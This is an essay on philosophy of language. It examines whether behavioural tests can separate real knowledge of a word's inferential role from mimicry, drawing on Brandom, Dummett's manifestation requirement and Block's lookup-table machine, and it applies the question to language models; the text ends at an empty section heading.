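# Whether behavioural tests can tell a speaker who knows an inferential role from one who mimics it

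## What it is to know or to mimic an inferential role

Inferentialism is a family of theories in the philosophy of language on which the meaning of a word is its inferential role, the part the word plays in reasoning. The role includes what justifies a claim that uses the word, what can be inferred from that claim, and what the claim rules out. To know the meaning is to know that role. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars first developed the idea systematically in the middle of the twentieth century. It is now most often called "conceptual role semantics", and *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) lists "inferential" and "functional" role semantics as variants.

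People usually find out whether somebody knows a word by asking questions. An inferentialist would ask what follows from a claim that uses the word and what conflicts with it. But a schoolchild can recite a proof without understanding it, and a speaker might similarly reproduce the right inferences for a word without knowing its inferential role. Philosophers disagree about whether a behavioural test could detect such a speaker, and some doubt that a speaker who passed every possible test could be merely mimicking the role. The disagreement now matters in practice because language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about almost any word and learned to do so largely by predicting text that people wrote.

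### Two worked cases

The word "and" has about the simplest inferential role there is. The logician Gerhard Gentzen showed how to define such words by two kinds of rule. An introduction rule gives what suffices for a claim that contains the word, and an elimination rule gives what follows from one. For "and" they run:

- Introduction: from A, together with B, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A; from "A and B", infer B.

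Anyone who accepts "It is raining" and "It is cold" may infer "It is raining and it is cold". Anyone who accepts the compound may infer either part. It follows that the compound conflicts with anything that conflicts with either part. The same holds for any two sentences joined by "and".

A material inference is one that is good because of the meanings of its non-logical words. Sellars and Brandom hold that such inferences give ordinary words their content. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom gives the example of inferring "Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh" from "Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton". This inference depends on the meanings of "west" and "east", so replacing "east" with "north" makes it bad, even though the sentences keep their grammatical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* treats "vixen" similarly: from "x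 is a female fox" one may infer "x is a vixen", and from that "x is a mammal". One could add that "x is a vixen" rules out "x is male".

Brandom holds that the inference about Pittsburgh is materially good without any added premise. A logician may object that it only looks material, because the unspoken premise "If one place is west of another, the second is east of the first" would make it valid by its form alone. Brandom replies that material goodness comes first in the order of explanation, because formal validity can be defined from it but not the reverse: an inference is good by its form if it is good and stays good under every substitution for its non-logical words. Crediting a speaker with silent knowledge of the extra premise also explains little if the speaker only ever uses it to tell good steps from bad ones. Sellars, whom Brandom quotes on this, also listed but rejected a harsher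 option, that such steps are not inferences at all but "activated associations which mimic inference". People have since raised the same suspicion about language models, in nearly the same words.

Knowing a word's inferential role means knowing both when the word applies and what follows from applying it. Brandom imagines an infallible detector that lights up only in the presence of "gleeb" things. Its owner would apply the word without error and still have no idea what he was saying about a thing when he called it gleeb. But hardly anybody knows the whole of a role. Brandom concedes that a metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than he does, because she has mastered inferences that he can only approximate. So a wrong answer alone does not show that a speaker is mimicking, and a tester has to decide beforehand which inferences matter for the word. If every inference counted, no two speakers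 would mean the same thing by a word, because no two accept exactly the same inferences, but inferentialists have no agreed way to choose among them.

The main rivals of inferentialism start from reference or truth. On these theories, "vixen" stands for female foxes, a sentence gets its meaning from the conditions under which it would be true, and good inferences are those that preserve truth. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases through dialogue, describes inferentialism as inverting this order of explanation. One argument for the inversion is that two words can refer to the same thing but differ in what they convey. Someone may accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does, although they are the same substance. The two terms differ in the inferences that person is ready to draw.

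Whether meaning is reference or inferential role matters a good deal for testing. If it is reference, a quiz about what follows from what tests only part of what a speaker has to know. If it is inferential role, the quiz may test all of it, depending on which steps belong to the role. Some inferentialists count only steps from sentence to sentence. Others also count the step from seeing a fox to saying "fox" and the step from a sentence to an action, and no written quiz could test either of these.

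### What "only mimics it" can mean

Sometimes calling a speaker a mimic means that the speaker would go wrong if asked more questions. Brandom's example is a parrot that says "That's red" in front of red things. It is right every time on one kind of question, but it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". A partial mimic gives a knower's answers to the questions asked but would differ from a knower on some others. Partial mimics can do much better than a parrot. Someone might have learnt every dictionary fact about vixens and still say yes when a tester asks whether a vixen could father cubs. That gap existed before the tester asked, since, as Block notes, a conceptual role covers what would happen in circumstances that never arise as well as what does happen. The answers a tester records are therefore only a sample of the role. The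 British philosopher Michael Dummett held that implicit knowledge of meaning must make an observable difference to what a speaker does or can do. Anyone who follows him will look only for this kind of mimicry.

A different complaint is about how a speaker arrives at its answers, so no number of right answers can meet it. Suppose a speaker would give a knower's reply to every possible question, but by the wrong process. Block, for example, imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a giant store of possible conversations. If such a speaker does not know the role, it is a complete mimic. People who find it plausible that the speaker does not know the role believe that two speakers with identical answers can differ in what they know, because the process behind the answers matters.

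One can also suspect a speaker of complete mimicry because nothing binds it to what it says, whatever its answers or machinery. In Brandom's theory, a claim binds the speaker to a commitment, to which the speaker may or may not be entitled, and a speaker whom nothing binds has not made a claim, however good its inferences. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this against language models. It argues that inferentialism requires someone who can give and ask for reasons, make commitments and be responsible for them, and that these are normative states, which no mere tendency to behave amounts to. The paper adds that such states presuppose conscious agency, which goes beyond Brandom's passage on the parrot, where he calls it easy but uninformative to say that the parrot lacks awareness. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the same objection without appealing to conscious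 agency. It holds that models put forward candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, while people keep the score of who has committed themselves to what.

This last complaint reflects an older disagreement among inferentialists about what a role consists of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some identify it with the transitions a speaker makes or is disposed to make, and others with the transitions a speaker ought to make. If a role consisted only of dispositions to outward behaviour, a complete mimic would be impossible, because anyone disposed to take all the right steps would have the role. A complete mimic would be possible if the role consisted of dispositions to move between inner states, or of norms.

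### What a tester can use

The easiest evidence to gather is which inferences a speaker draws, accepts and rejects when answering questions. Its value depends heavily on the choice of questions. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat success on a task as defeasible evidence of the competence behind it. They recommend using new items, together with controls that rule out success through shortcuts or familiarity.

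A tester can also teach or correct the speaker and see which other answers change. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill (2022) write that someone who knows the role of "postage stamp" knows, as soon as credit cards become a form of payment, that stamps can be paid for with them. A speaker who had only stored a list of facts about stamps would need to be taught this separately. Piantadosi and Hill also cite an experiment in which language models, after a few examples that tied words to the things they stand for, aligned their own structure with the real one. They take this to suggest that the models already had the right relations between the words.

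Internal structure can also provide evidence. Researchers can read and alter a language model's inner states far more freely than a person's. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been using the information, which a correlation alone would not have shown. A behavioural test cannot supply such evidence, because it uses only what a tester puts to a speaker and what the speaker does in reply. It can include teaching and correction, but not examining or altering the speaker's inner states.

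### Why the question presses for language models

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so as to raise the sum

$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

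where $x_t$ is the token that in fact came at position $t$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective in this form. Take a text that runs "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, so Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". A model that gave "east" a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1 to the sum at that point, and one that gave it 0.1 adds about −2.3, so training pushes the second towards the first.

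Further training turns this text predictor into a system that answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook, distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the form of a good response, from preference tuning, in which a learned judge scores its outputs, and from training on rewards that a program can check, for instance by running a unit test. Developers then often wrap the model in further code so that it can use tools and respond to the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness.

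Pretraining gives us reason to worry about mimicry. It rewards a model for continuing text as the original writers did, and most of them knew what their words meant. Within the range of the training text, a model that had learnt the inferential role of "west" would score well, but so would one that had learnt only which words tend to follow which. We seldom have this worry about human speakers, because no human has read that much text or could remember it. It does not follow that a language model only predicts text. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores the later stages of training.

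Piantadosi and Hill argue that training on text can teach a model real conceptual roles. They are responding to the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use their words. The octopus cannot pick out a coconut when it has to, and Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot teach meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without proving it, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no discernible referent, and "perpetual motion machine" could not have one, yet both are meaningful. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. No one has surveyed all these possible referents, and the concept is held together by its relation to paying, letters and delivery.

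Piantadosi and Hill point out that human conceptual roles generated the text, so the text carries traces of them, much as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity from which an observer can infer a theory of it. Whether a given model has recovered the roles is then an empirical question, and they take the models' success on tasks that depend on relations between concepts as evidence that the models have recovered them in part. They do not claim a perfect match with human concepts, and they treat reference as an optional part of a role, one that the octopus lacks. They also define roles over a system's internal states and say that the way to find out what a model means is to examine how those states relate to each other, so on their account right answers are indirect evidence.

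Millière and Buckner find it unclear whether statistical correlations between tokens amount to inferential roles or "merely simulate" them without the normative force that roles require. They add that Block's original version of the theory placed conceptual roles between perception and action, neither of which a language model has in any straightforward sense. Harnesses and tools have weakened the second point somewhat, since a model can now act and take in the results, but they don't obviously weaken the point about norms.

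In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) challenge the argument in its easiest case, the word "and". They grant that a model conforms to both rules for "and", but observe that an AND-gate does too. An AND-gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and its 1s and 0s may stand for high and low voltage or for any other pair of states. The pattern expresses conjunction only if the sentences on either side of "and" express propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's sentences never do.

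How much this proves depends on how much structure one considers. The gate conforms to only one pattern. A model's "and" joins sentences about vixens and compass points, which enter into material inferences of their own, and an inferentialist can say that this larger network of inferences gives the sentences their content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that any set of symbols has endless possible interpretations until a speaker's intentions and beliefs settle on one, and that models have no attitudes of the right kind. This disagreement is no longer about whether the model uses "and" correctly.

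Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five. The first is that models have only syntax, and the second is that they have inferential but not referential meaning. The other three add reference, through internal structure, causal chains running through a linguistic community, or training on human feedback. Søgaard defends a sixth view, that all language models have both kinds of meaning, from internal and external causes together. Four of the five published views thus already grant models inferential meaning, and Søgaard suspects that defenders of the syntax-only view would grant it too if pressed. But he uses the term in a fairly thin sense, for a broad and interpretable network of relations between concepts. A philosopher who thinks that a speaker must be answerable for its claims could accept that models have such a network and still call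 them mimics.

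## The view that knowledge of meaning must show in behaviour

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett argued that knowledge of meaning must show in what a speaker does or could do. On this view, a mimic who matched a knowing speaker in all actual and possible behaviour would also know the meaning. Dummett made the argument mainly in *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic* (1975) and *What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976). He later revised part of it but still held that knowledge of meaning must show in behaviour.

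The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* explains that Dummett began from Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. His account of use brings him close to inferentialism. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), he says that a speaker must know what evidence or premises establish a statement, what follows from it, and how that bears on her actions. This is an inferential role in the broad sense, which runs from observation to action.

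### How the argument runs

Some knowledge of meaning must be implicit, in that the speaker has it without being able to state it. If knowing what a word means always required being able to state its meaning, a speaker who knew "vixen" would have to be able to say something like "female fox", and to know "female" and "fox" she would have to state their meanings in yet other words. Nobody could then learn a first language, because a learner would need a fairly rich language before she could know the meaning of a single word.

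A speaker can show that she has explicit knowledge by stating it, but she can't do this with implicit knowledge. Dummett argues in the 1975 essay that we say nothing about her by crediting her with implicit knowledge unless we can explain how it shows itself. By this observable-difference criterion, there must be "an observable difference between the behaviour or capacities" of someone who has the knowledge and someone who lacks it.

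*The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* supports the demand in another way. Someone who knows no Hungarian may learn from a friend that a certain Hungarian sentence is true and still have no idea what it says. Ordinarily we would say that the friend differs from him in understanding the sentence. But a philosopher who wants to explain what understanding a language is cannot use that answer. He has to say how the knowledge guides what speakers say and how they respond to others, and Dummett treats this as the same as saying what the knowledge consists in.

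Dummett also argues that no part of meaning can lie beyond use, because people have to be able to learn meanings and communicate them. A child learns the past tense by finding out which situations justify past-tense statements, such as when she remembers what happened, and her teachers have nothing else to show her. And if a speaker attached something to a word that never affected how he used it, his hearers could not find out about it, so it could not be part of what he tells them. In *Anti-Realism*, a doctoral thesis, Slade (1982) defends a position like Dummett's and so wants a theory of meaning to describe only what is "exhaustively manifest in use".

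Learnability alone is weak ground for the view that knowledge of meaning must show in behaviour. The philosopher Colin McGinn imagined people rooted like trees to the north side of a mountain. They see sheep disappear towards the south side and come back, and to explain this they form a picture of what happens there, which none of them can ever observe. They seem to have learned to think about something that no teacher could show them. A follower of Dummett can ask how this extra understanding shows in what these people say and do, but then the argument is no longer about learning. Slade likewise holds that the demand for manifestation comes first, because it is a condition on crediting anyone with knowledge of meaning.

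Dummett applied the criterion to human speakers, in particular to challenge what realists say about them. Realists hold that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever find out, such as a statement that it rained on a certain spot a million years ago. Understanding such a statement would then partly consist in knowing what it is for it to be true undetectably. Dummett objects in the 1976 essay that no practical ability could show this knowledge, because speakers can exercise their abilities only on situations they can recognise. If he is right, realist philosophers credit ordinary people with an understanding that nobody has.

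### What counts as an observable difference

The word "capacities" makes Dummett's criterion much broader. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, distinguishes capacities from dispositions. To a first approximation, one can specify a disposition by a possibly infinite list of conditionals that link inputs to outputs, such as "if $i_1$ obtains, the speaker emits $o_1$". The conditionals for a capacity also mention inner states, as in "if the speaker is in state $s_a$ and $i_a$ obtains, the speaker emits $o_a$". A witness who knows what "vixen" means but has decided to keep quiet is not disposed to answer questions about vixens. She still has the capacity, because she would answer if she wanted to. The criterion therefore covers more than what speakers have said or would say if asked now. A tester who has only the replies may miss a capacity that meets the criterion.

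Wright (1989), in *Misconstruals Made Manifest*, lists the abilities that go with understanding an ordinary statement. A speaker can tell favourable evidence from unfavourable and neutral evidence, recognise what the statement follows from and what follows from it, use it in explanations, and use it to report what other people believe. She must also be able to judge whether she and others are using it properly. People can do many things well without having the concepts needed to judge their performance, but Wright thinks this is impossible with language.

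A speaker can have some of these abilities without the others, so partial mimics are possible. Dummett describes an infant whose parents have encouraged him to say "Doggie" when he sees a dog. He does this correctly, but when his mother says "Doggie" in the next room, he does not take her to be telling him that there is a dog there. In Dummett's view, he has been trained in the practice but does not yet know the language. Anyone who watched him for a while could notice that he lacked this ability to learn from what others say.

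Whether the criterion also excludes a complete mimic depends on whether every relevant capacity would show up in answers to questions. This is plausible for "and", but less so for Wright's example, "This is salty", said of a sample of food. Understanding that statement involves what he calls neighbourhood abilities, such as reasoning to and from it, and also the ability to recognise a salty taste by tasting. He is strongly inclined to say that someone who could never acquire the tasting ability would not really understand the statement, however well she managed the rest. He compares her to a person with monochrome vision who picks up indirect grounds for claims about colour. Such a speaker might pass every written test but would fail if asked to identify salty food by tasting it.

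The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that the demand for manifestation is ill-conceived until somebody specifies the powers of the intended audience. Wright replies that the audience is anyone who understands the statement. The speaker must convince such people that her understanding has the character she claims, and she cannot do this just by saying so. Wittgenstein imagined a realist and an idealist who teach their children to talk about physical objects in the same way, except that one child learns to say that these objects exist independently of our perceptions and the other learns to deny it. He asked whether the children would differ in anything but their battle-cry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett found a dispute in mathematics where the two sides do differ in more than their battle-cry, because they accept different inferences. By the same reasoning,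 a tester learns little from asking a language model whether it understands a word, and gets better evidence from the model's other uses of the word.

### The robot

Dummett also writes in the 1976 essay that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning for the language "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. He says the same of a Martian who learned to speak a human language. Block, who quotes the passage, takes it to mean that inner processing matters only to the extent that it affects actual and potential behaviour.

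Block rejects that view but thinks there is some truth in it. Suppose we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and published their articles in our journals, and psychologists then discovered that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. One species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its natural language, while the other first translated them into sentences that display their logical form. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

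The passage about the robot removes one common objection to language models, since computing probabilities for tokens would not by itself count against a model's knowing what words mean. But the robot has to behave in all the ways essential to a speaker, which is a demanding condition. On Dummett's account of use, a model that only exchanges text lacks part of the use of "salty", though it is hard to name any part of the use of "and" that it must lack. Dummett was also writing about knowledge of a whole language, and the passage gives a tester no way to decide how much of a speaker's behaviour is essential to knowing one word.

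### Was Dummett a behaviourist?

Many commentators have read the criterion as a behaviourist thesis, close to W. V. Quine's view of language. Behaviourists about a mental state hold that being in it is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Block reviews the standard objections. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take the one in front of her if she believes it is a tube of axle grease, so we can't say what a desire leads people to do without mentioning their other mental states. A good enough actor could also hide pain or fake it.

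These objections do less damage to a view about knowledge of meaning. The criterion is about capacities, so a speaker who hides her knowledge is not a counterexample. It is also hard to find a counterexample in a speaker who only pretends to know. Before giving his own counterexample, Block grants that it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Similarly, it seems that a man who could pretend to understand "vixen" in every possible conversation would have to know what the word means.

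Other interpreters think the behaviourist reading is unfaithful to Dummett, and *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* supports them. Dummett says there that a theory of meaning should make speech intelligible as an activity of rational agents, and should not aspire to be a causal theory that treats human beings as natural objects that make and react to sounds. We make an unfamiliar ceremony intelligible in this way when we describe the practice and the institutions around it, even without being able to predict what each participant will do. The behaviour that counts for Dummett thus includes asserting something, objecting to it and acting on it, which are more than sounds and movements. Slade adds that a position like Dummett's does not require reducing meaningful statements to those we could be sure of verifying or refuting.

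The charge has more force against a further demand of Dummett's. He calls a theory of meaning "modest" if it assumes that its readers need no explanation of what it is to grasp the concepts that words express, and he wants a theory to give that explanation. Suppose a theory explains grasping the concept of a fox as, among other things, being able to recognise that something is a fox. A critic will object that this uses the very concept it was meant to explain. Yet without that concept, only sounds and movements seem to be left for the theory to describe.

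The reading on which Dummett is not a behaviourist also makes his criterion harder to apply to a suspected mimic. An observer who reports that a speaker asserted something and then withdrew it has already treated the speaker as an agent with reasons. This is uncontroversial when the speaker is a person, but whether a language model asserts anything is part of the dispute, so anyone who tests a model by its assertions has assumed an answer.

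### Dummett's change of mind

In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett says that his earlier description of a theory of meaning, as a theoretical representation of the practical ability to speak a language, was wrong or at least incomplete. He gives the example of a character in a P. G. Wodehouse novel who, when asked whether she can speak Spanish, replies that she doesn't know because she has never tried. The joke works because someone who knows no Spanish cannot even try. A non-swimmer knows what swimming is and can jump in and attempt it, but someone without Spanish does not know what speaking it would be, and two pranksters talking Spanish-sounding nonsense could fool him. Someone learning a language mostly has to learn what to do, and Dummett considers this knowledge as substantial as knowledge of any explicit theory.

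He was also struck by how readily people can say whether they understand. If understanding were just a practical ability, someone asked whether he understood the word "anaphora" might sensibly reply "I have no idea: try me out". People do sometimes discover that they had not understood a lecture that had seemed clear. Usually, though, they can answer at once and without error, whereas with a puzzle they have to go by how their earlier attempts turned out.

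Dummett then restricted the term "implicit knowledge" to what a speaker cannot formulate unaided but would recognise when shown a formulation. Many people who write "fitting" with two t's and "crediting" with one could not state the rule they follow, but would probably recognise it if they heard it. The rule depends on whether the last syllable of the verb is stressed and its vowel short. A complete theory of meaning for English does not meet this condition, because most speakers would not understand it and those who did would argue about whether it was correct. Dummett concluded that some knowledge of a language is explicit, some is a practical ability to follow rules of grammar, and the deepest part is a complex of acquired practices that together make up a grasp of content.

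In his 1978 lecture *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?*, Dummett already defended the view that speakers need both practical skill and implicit knowledge of rules, according to the abstract of the Spanish version, *Practical knowledge and knowledge of language* (2019). *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* asks how a speaker could follow a theory as a rule while knowing it only implicitly, and finds Dummett's answer confused.

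Despite this, Dummett says explicitly that the demand for manifestation still stands, even though linguistic competence is genuine knowledge. But he now insists that language is a vehicle for a person's own thoughts as well as a means of talking to others, and that nobody could grasp content merely by mastering an outward practice. A hearer takes in a remark, compares it with what she already believes and draws consequences from it, often in silence and sometimes with no lasting effect. Her capacity to do this may well show on other occasions, but much of her understanding goes on where nobody can observe it.

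The same book contains a thought experiment that now seems to apply to language models. A Martian studies chess players without realising that they are rational agents. He can examine two players with his instruments and predict every move of their game, so he can pass as a player by making the moves that a particular human would have made. Dummett denies that the Martian even knows the rules, because he cannot tell which of the moves that nobody ever makes are illegal, which are legal but stupid, and which are so brilliant that nobody has thought of them. Dummett says that, in the same way, a Martian who could accurately predict what people say would still be unable to speak.

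This is compatible with the passage about the robot, because the Martian in that passage has learned to speak, while the chess-watcher only predicts. The chess case also satisfies the criterion, since the Martian would fail if asked whether some unheard-of move is legal. The language case is harder because a full predictive theory of what people say would cover their answers when asked whether a move is legal or a sentence makes sense, so the Martian could give those answers too. He would still have no notion that people speak for a purpose, but it is not obvious how this would have to show in his behaviour.

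A network that has only been pretrained is in much the same position as the Martian. Later training can give it a standard to meet other than resembling people. Whether it is trying to meet that standard depends on its purposes, and Dummett thinks that only a creature with purposes can follow rules.

### Does the same behaviour mean the same knowledge?

Write $K(x)$ for "x has a certain piece of implicit knowledge", and $B(x)$ for everything that x does or has the capacity to do. On a weak reading, the criterion says only that the knowledge brings with it some observable capacity $M$ that not everyone has:

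$$K(x) \rightarrow M(x).$$

Anyone without $M$ then lacks the knowledge, but somebody might have $M$ and lack the knowledge too. On a strong reading, the criterion says that everyone who has the knowledge differs observably from everyone who lacks it. This is logically equivalent to

$$B(x) = B(y) \rightarrow \big(K(x) \leftrightarrow K(y)\big),$$

or in words, that the same behaviour and capacities always mean the same knowledge. Dummett's phrase about "someone" who has the knowledge and "someone" who lacks it would bear either reading. He needs the strong one for the robot, and only the strong one excludes a complete mimic.

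Not all of his arguments support that strong a claim. The regress argument shows that some knowledge of meaning is not explicit, but it has no bearing on whether that knowledge must show in behaviour. His point that we must be able to say how implicit knowledge manifests itself supports only the weak reading. Similarly, doctors could not have begun to talk about measles if it had no symptoms, but a patient can have the same rash from another cause.

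The argument from communication goes further. If two speakers would use a word identically in every possible situation, no hearer could find out that one of them meant something extra by it, so it is hard to see how the extra could be part of the word's meaning. Someone who suspects complete mimicry can accept this. He can agree that the use of "vixen" shows everything there is to know about it and still say that the mimic does not know it, because the argument is about what there is to know, not what it takes to know it.

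Dummett closes this gap by treating an account of how the knowledge shows as an account of what it consists in. If knowing a meaning is having certain capacities, then whatever has the capacities knows the meaning. Wright openly acknowledges that this is a premise. He uses the name "Manifestability Principle" for the idea that understanding consists in a complex of publicly appraisable abilities. He says that the principle rules out any picture of understanding as an interior state that explains competent use, and that the whole challenge to realism presupposes it. P. F. Strawson, whom Wright quotes, did not share the premise. He thought that a speaker's responses to the situations she meets might be governed by a conception of something she cannot observe. If such a conception explains the abilities, something else could conceivably produce the same abilities.

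Linguists have had a similar dispute over grammar. Noam Chomsky explained speech by rules that speakers know but often cannot put into words, and Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker actually has when many sets of rules fit the speaker's behaviour. On the strong reading of Dummett's criterion, two speakers with the same capacities cannot differ in knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) instead looks for tacit knowledge that could cause and explain a model's behaviour, much as Gareth Evans had proposed for human speakers. This approach requires an account of which causes would count as knowledge. Block's machine that looks up its replies is the best-known attempt to describe a cause that would not.

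## The view that the process behind the answers matters

In 1981 Block described a machine that could reply sensibly to anything a person typed to it, and argued that it would have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason. He used the machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do and have the capacity to do, yet differ in their processing so that one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. If the same is true of knowing what a word means, complete mimics are possible and the strong reading of Dummett's criterion is false.

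### The claim under attack

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thinks judges are too easy to fool. He cites a two-hundred-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock phrases. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge, and grants for the sake of argument that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without circularity. This gives him the strongest version of the view he opposes, which is that being intelligent, at least in conversation, means having the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

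This definition makes the capacity both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. The older objections to behaviourism threaten only the claim that it is necessary. A paralysed person can think without being disposed to answer anybody, but she still has the capacity, as does the witness who has decided to keep quiet about vixens.

The older objections do not count against the second claim, because pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. Block designed his machine to provide an objection that does. It has no wishes or other mental states, so it isn't pretending in the ordinary sense.

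### How the machine works

Take all the strings of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour or less. English has finitely many words, so the number of these strings is enormous but finite. Some of them read as conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. Block imagines a large, clever and very well funded team of programmers who write out every one of these. To make the replies convincing, they answer as a particular person would, and he suggests his Aunt Bertha. They record the strings on tape for a simple machine, which works like this:

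1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on in this way until the hour is up.

The programmers have stored a reply on the tape for whatever the interrogator might say at each point. The machine can even seem to learn. If the interrogator explains a new word and then asks what follows from a claim that uses it, the tape contains the answer a good pupil would have given.

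In a more economical version, the programmers write just one reply to each thing the interrogator could say at each point. The recorded conversations then form a tree that branches only at the interrogator's turns. Suppose that the interrogator can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn and takes 20 turns. The tree has 1,000 branches after the first turn, 1,000,000 after the second and

$$1000^{20} = 10^{60}$$

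after the last. The Earth contains about $10^{50}$ atoms, so a machine that used a single atom for each branch would need ten billion Earths.

A real interrogator has far more than 1,000 remarks to choose from. Block cites an old estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could then be any of $10^{1500}$ strings. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences produce branches in the tree, which reduces the number to $10^{750}$.

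Block does not think these numbers weaken his argument. His opponents are saying what intelligence is, so he thinks a counterexample only has to be logically possible to refute them. Some object that the machine can only pass tests up to a fixed length. Block replies that nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years either, and that the programmers could provide for conversations as long as a human lifetime.

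### Why Block denies that it is intelligent

Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. A two-way radio also gives out sensible replies that somebody else thought of, but that person has heard the questions. Nobody hears the questions put to the machine, so a behaviourist cannot say that the capacity to answer belongs to someone else. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we no longer take his play as evidence of his intelligence.

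Block argues that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as children do whatever they owe to their parents. This is his reply to the objection that every intelligent machine would owe its intelligence to its designers. He adds in a note that the basic trouble with the machine with the tape is that its processing is of the most elementary sort, not that its intelligence is borrowed. It would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape without any programmers.

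This is also why psychologism does not count Martians as unintelligent for reasoning by different mechanisms from ours. It excludes at least one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. Block admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that intelligent processing needs. But if someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That seems a fair way to refute a definition, but it is less helpful for judging a system that is neither a tape-searcher nor a person, because that requires knowing how rich the processing must be.

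### From intelligence to inferential roles

Suppose that Aunt Bertha knows what "vixen" means. The machine gives her answer to every question about vixens that could come up in an hour, but it never infers one thing about vixens from another. Its answers to "Is a vixen female?" and "Could a vixen father cubs?" are on different stretches of tape, and changing either one would leave the other as it was. An inferentialist who takes roles to consist of transitions between inner states can therefore say that the machine has only a record of how somebody else uses the word. One who takes them to consist of dispositions to outward behaviour has to say that the machine knows what the word means.

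Block also mentions a case closer to knowledge of meaning, in which someone who understands only English memorises sensible replies in Chinese. She plainly can think, but it still seems wrong to say that she knows what the Chinese words mean. The argument therefore applies to knowledge of meaning as well as to intelligence, and this version is in one way more persuasive, because we do not have to decide whether a machine can think.

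But the memoriser's ignorance would show if we looked at more than her replies. If somebody handed her a note in Chinese saying the building was on fire, she might write an alarmed reply and stay in her chair. Like Dummett's infant who says "Doggie", she cannot learn from what others tell her, and a follower of Dummett would count that as an observable difference. To remove this difference, Block needs a robot with recorded responses to everything it could see, hear and feel. He argues that this is possible in principle. An intelligent creature's eyes could deliver pictures made of dots, like those in a newspaper, and it could receive only finitely many sequences of such pictures in a given time. The programmers could list those sequences too, and the robot would leave the burning building. Only this robot is a complete mimic, and our intuitions about it are probably less reliable than those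 about someone who has memorised some Chinese.

The argument is weaker for very simple words. Block objects to elementary processing, but the rules for "and" are themselves elementary. Relying on memory does not rule out knowledge either. A child who has learnt by heart that seven eights are fifty-six knows it, and most people probably just remember that vixens are female. But they store that fact once and apply it in sentences they have never encountered, whereas the machine stores a separate record for every use.

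In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions for handling Chinese characters, and his replies convince people outside the room that he understands Chinese. The case resembles the memorised Chinese, but Searle uses it to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block makes the much weaker claim that a trivial program could in principle pass the test. Block thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. If Searle's argument is sound, it counts against every language model, whereas Block's counts only against one whose processing is about as crude as the trivial program's. At the end of his paper, Block suggests that a robot might not think even if it computed, step by step, what a person's neurons would do, but he later told Shieber that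 this went too far.

### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

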